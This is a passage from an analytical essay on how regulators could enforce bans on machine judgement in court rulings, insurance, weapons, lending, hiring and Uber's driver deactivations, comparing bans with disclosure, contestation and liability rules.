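In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, issued a policy on AI for the state's lower courts. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* lists its ten guidelines. The sixth forbids using AI tools "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances". The policy applies to district judges and to the staff, clerks and interns who work for them. Madhyamam's *Kerala HC issues policy prohibiting AI in judicial decision-making* reports that a breach can lead to disciplinary action. Gujarat's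 High Court has since adopted its own policy, which, according to TaxGuru, includes a section on personal accountability.

The third guideline lets judges use approved databases in which AI summarises case law, as long as they verify every citation. This weakens the seemingly strong ban in the sixth guideline, because a judge might base a finding on a summary that left out the one precedent against it, and verifying the citations would not reveal the missing case.

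Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's decision about whether a treatment is medically necessary "shall be made only by a licensed physician" or another licensed clinician with the right expertise (quoted in Proskauer, *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*). Software may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. It also may not rely solely on a "group dataset", meaning data about other patients. The bank's model judges borrowers in roughly that way. Insurers that break the law may face civil and criminal penalties (Reed Smith, 2024).

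The verbs don't include "approve", so an insurer might be able to let a program approve easy requests, though a strict reading of the main sentence would rule that out too. It makes sense to treat the two outcomes differently, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may harm the patient's health.

The US Department of Defense's rule on weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, is looser. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the directive has never defined "appropriate levels". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* calls this a flexible standard, which in practice means people must be able to understand the system, intervene and override it. An inspector could check that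 a weapon has the necessary controls without learning whether anyone uses them. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) 90 days to update it. The department's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August, and the department does not appear to have announced a replacement since. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January 2026 memo had apparently already dropped the human-judgement requirement. The directive was still listed seven months later, so the memo doesn't seem to have repealed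 it.

A department official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That promise goes further than the directive. It is also hard to reconcile with the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April, which foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Senate bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for planning attacks, but it doesn't define the phrase either.

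Even a clearer rule can be waived. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or refusals of government benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions, if other law and government-wide policy permit it. The officer must document the reasons. A waiver could therefore permit what an inspector would otherwise report as a violation. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that nobody has to tell Congress or the public about a waiver, and that waivers never expire.

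### An inspector at the bank

If a legislature passed a strong ban on machine judgement in lending, with no waivers, an inspector sent to a bank would have to list every component in the decision chain, identify which are learned models, establish what each one influenced, and prove what the people did.

Her list depends on what people tell her. The bank's software register includes the scoring model and the program that summarises files. It doesn't include the chatbot that the loan officer consults on his own phone about difficult applicants, which leaves no trace in the bank's systems. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) mentions the controversy over a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court who used ChatGPT in a bail case. People know he used it because he put the chatbot's answer in his order. Kerala now requires its courts to record every use of AI, but a judge who broke the sixth guideline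 would have to report the breach himself under the eighth, so the log will mostly contain permitted uses.

Records made during development are more promising, because programmers have less reason to hide anything. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that US military software teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software since September 2026. A record like this could show the bank's inspector that a language model chose the 25% limit in the irregular-income program, which she could never tell from the code.

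To find out which components are learned, she needs their documentation, which the bank may not have if it bought the score from another company. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, notes that the company behind COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending, provides limited documentation. Researchers have had to reconstruct the score from outside, and their attempts suggest it is close to a simple regression. SB 1120 addresses this problem in medicine by requiring insurers to keep their tools open to state inspection, but a regulator has less power over a supplier abroad.

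To find out whether a component influenced a decision, an inspector reruns the applicant's file with that component changed or switched off. This works only if the bank has kept the version of the software it used for the decision. If the supplier updates the model every month and the inspector arrives eight months after the refusal, the current version might give the applicant 9.5%, which is below the cut-off. She can't tell whether the old version gave a score above the cut-off, such as 12%, or whether an officer refused the loan despite a score below it. She also can't test whether the officer would have refused the loan without seeing the score.

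It is hardest to prove what the people did, because most of the evidence comes from them. The bank's records show that the officer pressed "confirm" and typed "payment record considered, refusal appropriate". He may have written that before deciding or after the applicant complained, or he may have had a language model write it for all forty files. A tamper-proof ledger would show when he entered the text but not whether it was true. Measuring his share in the decisions requires many cases, and even then can't show whether he agreed with the machine after careful thought or neglected to check.

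A court can ease this problem by making the company prove that its human review was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard an appeal about drivers whom Uber had permanently removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said that a team of employees had reviewed the drivers' cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what the employees knew or were qualified to do.

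Enforcement takes staff. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), an October audit by the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten project officials the auditors surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division promotes principles and doesn't police the weapons directive, and with so few staff it is unlikely to be reconstructing individual decisions. Outsiders can't do this instead, because the department has disclosed little about which weapons go through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s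 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Why the answers alone cannot settle it

An inspector who can't get documents might instead test the system by feeding it invented applicants and studying the results. Such tests can reveal a lot about what the system does, but not whether people wrote the rule it applies.

Suppose the bank's model uses only an applicant's income band and number of late payments. It gives these scores, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%:

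| Monthly income | No late payment | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 | 9%, lend | 17%, refuse | 31%, refuse |
| 4,000 to 7,000 | 6%, lend | 12%, refuse | 24%, refuse |
| Over 7,000 | 4%, lend | 8%, lend | 17%, refuse |

A credit committee that had never seen a model could have written the rule "Refuse anyone with two or more late payments, and anyone with one late payment who earns 7,000 or less." This rule gives the same answer as the model in all nine cells. The strong ban permits the committee's rule and forbids the model, but a test based only on answers must pass both or fail both, so it will be wrong about one of them. More test cases wouldn't help, because the rule and the model give the same answer for every possible applicant.

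The argument holds for any system with a finite number of possible inputs, since somebody could in principle write out its answers as a table. In practice, a system's size and contents can suggest how it was made. A committee might write nine cells but not 10,000 irregular exceptions, and an inspector would be right to suspect a training procedure if a missing income earned more points than an income of 6,000 a month. These clues depend on how people usually write rules, though, and a small learned model may show neither.

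American courts already use a score of this kind. The Public Safety Assessment, which judges consult before trial, adds up whole-number points for nine facts about a defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its weights appear to come from logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Another widely used instrument, the LSI-R, grew out of clinical and criminological research, and its designers specified the form of the calculation themselves. A clerk could not tell from the two score sheets which instrument's weights came from regression and which calculation was specified by its designers.

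The bank could even train a model, copy out its nine answers, delete the model and have the committee adopt the table as policy. The judgement seems to be the members' own if they discussed whether one late payment should rule out an applicant on 6,000 euros a month and were ready to defend the answer, but not if they signed the table because it performed well. The program is identical in both cases, so the inspector would need the minutes, the emails and the accounts of the people who were in the room.

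### Uber's deactivated drivers

The case with the largest penalty so far for automated decisions avoided most of these difficulties. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026) for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. CNIL, the French regulator, helped with the case. Only Meta, which Ireland fined 1.2 billion euros in 2023, has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

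The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority had already fined Uber 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers properly and 290 million for sending their data outside the EU.

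The authority found two kinds of unlawful decision. Uber temporarily suspended drivers whom its systems had flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of drivers flagged for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Uber also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The CNIL says that both kinds of decision counted as automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that drivers suddenly lost their income.

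Uber disputes the decision and says it will appeal. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, but this overstates the amount because the fine also covers other years and suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover in 2025, not on the number of drivers. Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently removed those drivers without human review.

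The two sides also disagree about whether Uber ever automated permanent deactivations. Uber told Reuters that it never had, while the authority says computers sometimes carried them out for low ratings. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" does this, which would imply that it once did. The reports also differ on the period, with Reuters giving 2018 to 2022 and DutchNews.nl 2020 to 2022. The appeal may settle both points, but probably not soon, since the fine came about six years after the first complaint.

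If Uber removed everyone whose average rating fell below a fixed number, it could argue that it made the decision itself when it chose the number. The software would then only have compared two figures, much like the payment-card system that, in the ICO's words, applies a rule a human has set.

The cut-off does look like the company's rule, but a rating reveals less about a driver than a card's type does about the card. With a cut-off of 4.7 out of 5, a new driver with nine five-star ratings and one one-star rating averages 4.6 and loses his account, while an established driver with 99 five-star ratings and one one-star rating averages 4.96 and keeps his. Whoever chose 4.7 may not have thought about new drivers, or about passengers who mark people down for their accent. The passengers judged individual trips and somebody at Uber chose the cut-off, but quite possibly nobody considered whether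 this particular driver should lose his livelihood.

The suspicion of fraud is a stronger example of a machine settling an open question. A route doesn't show whether a detour was necessary, and a program that decides a driver never meant to complete a trip is judging his intentions. Yet Uber presents the suspensions for suspected fraud as the milder measure because they were temporary.

The regulator didn't need to resolve any of this or show that software had judged anybody, because Article 22 concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, whether they come from a crude cut-off or a learned model. The regulator also relied on a finding that no person took part at all, which is much easier to establish than that a person took part but contributed nothing. The case would have been harder to win if Uber had paid someone to press "confirm".

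### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates automated hiring tools without banning them. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But these duties apply only if the tool's score or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, so enforcing the law, like enforcing a ban, requires determining how much the tool contributed to the decision.

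The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. They cover an employer that relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer can therefore give the score more weight and no longer be covered. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and an interview and a reference for 30% each, but not if the score and the interview count for 50% each, because the score then no longer outweighs every other criterion. An employer whose managers simply "take the score into account" can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

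To check compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers chose the phrase "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell these cases from a violation.

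The city's consumer and worker protection department was not in a much better position. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its enforcement in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that didn't comply, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

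Relying on complaints was probably a mistake, since a candidate who gets no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The department and the auditors were applying the same law, so part of the gap between one violation and 17 must come from a difference in effort, which better wording alone would not have fixed.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's new act on automated decisions, SB 26-189, replaced the state's first AI act and removes two of the inspector's tasks. First, she doesn't have to determine whether a component is learned. According to Mondaq, software that applies predefined rules or thresholds can fall under such laws even if nobody would call it AI, so the act treats the nine-cell table and the model behind it the same way. Second, she doesn't have to show that the officer approved the output without scrutiny, because even genuine, independent review doesn't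 necessarily take a system outside the act if its output materially influenced the decision.

An employer in New York can privately conclude that its tool falls outside the law and tell no one, but a lender in Colorado that wants to rely on the same conclusion needs evidence to overcome the state's presumption that the tool influenced the decision. Some of that evidence could still come from records written after the decision. The Colorado act also excludes content moderation and certain kinds of fraud prevention, so it might miss some suspensions like Uber's. Nobody yet knows how well the act works, because a court order restricts its enforcement.

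Colorado's act is easier to enforce partly because it requires less. It lets organisations use a score to influence a decision but imposes duties on those that do, whereas a ban would have to prevent that influence.

### Rules that don't depend on who judged

A legislature could go further and impose duties that apply regardless of how much a machine contributed to a decision. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform must give reasons when it restricts somebody's posts, payments or account because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. This applies whether a moderator or a program imposed the restriction, and the platform must disclose any part that automation played. Since the 1970s, American lenders have also had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. An inspector can check compliance with such duties by reading the notices that platforms and lenders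 send.

The letters may give little information. "One late payment" is a specific and accurate reason for refusing the applicant, but it doesn't tell her whether anyone considered why she paid late. A strict duty to explain can still restrict machines quite severely, even if it doesn't mention judgement. In a consultation draft of April 2026, the Dutch authority suggested that organisations may find it practically impossible to use an opaque language model lawfully for solely automated decisions, because they can't explain those decisions. Mondaq considers this one of the strictest positions so far and doubts that the laws generally demand perfect explanations.

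A right to contest the outcome lets the affected person check the decision. She is often the only one who knows what the file leaves out, so she can point out in one phone call an omission that an auditor could not find even with full access to the software. The right works whether a program or an official missed the fact, but few people use it. If the bank's applicants appealed as rarely as the policyholders in the nH Predict case, relying on appeals would leave most of the bank's mistakes uncorrected.

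If a bank were liable for outcomes, it would pay the losses of any applicant it wrongly refused, however it made the decision. It could use officers, models or any mixture that kept mistakes low, and it would have a reason to find out whether its reviewers catch errors, which no ban gives it. Liability suits cases with a correct answer that can be established later. The students whom Robodebt pursued, for example, either owed the money or didn't. Loans are harder because the bank may lawfully approve or refuse the same person, and nobody can show that she would have repaid money she never received. Liability would therefore cover the bank's factual mistakes but not its use of discretion, where judgement matters most.

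### The case for keeping a ban

Many rules survive poor enforcement. Tax inspectors miss a good deal of undeclared cash, but few people conclude that declaring it should be optional. How much a ban deters depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If a lender saves 500,000 euros a year by doing without real reviewers and has a 2% chance of getting caught, it has a financial reason to comply only if the fine exceeds 25 million euros. Uber's fine is well above that. New York's law allows at most 1,500 dollars for each violation and counts each day separately, so the maximum for a full year is about 550,000 dollars. At a 2% chance of detection, the expected cost is about 11,000 dollars. On these figures, the low penalty is as much a problem for New York as the law's definition.

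A ban can also work through people who never meet an inspector. A doctor at a Californian insurer whose manager wants her to follow the program's estimate can answer that the law reserves the decision for her. A district judge in Kerala who wants to keep his job has a reason not to paste a case into a chatbot, even if nobody would find out. Journalists and former employees, not regulators, exposed much of what the public knows about how American insurers use such programs, and a ban makes the practices they reveal illegal rather than just embarrassing.

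For some decisions, no later remedy is good enough. Liability and appeals come too late for a person killed by a weapon or a patient who died waiting for treatment. In those cases, a ban may be worth having even if it stops only the most blatant violations.

The strongest objection to a ban is that it makes honest people hide their use of AI. A judge who would have disclosed that he consulted an AI tool may consult it in secret instead, and the parties then lose the chance to challenge its output. Kerala could reduce this risk by treating disclosed use more leniently than concealed use. A ban can also leave a decision to people when a machine would make it better, as it would if it forced developers to approve every command themselves.

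If a law only restricts what software may do, an inspector has to look for judgement inside programs, where she may not be able to find it. SB 1120 also requires the clinician to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances. An inspector can ask the clinician what was in a patient's history and notice if he doesn't know. Lawmakers could similarly require a loan officer to read and answer any explanation an applicant sends before refusing her. The bank could then keep using its score, and a refusal letter that ignored the employer's letter on page 31 would be evidence of a breach.
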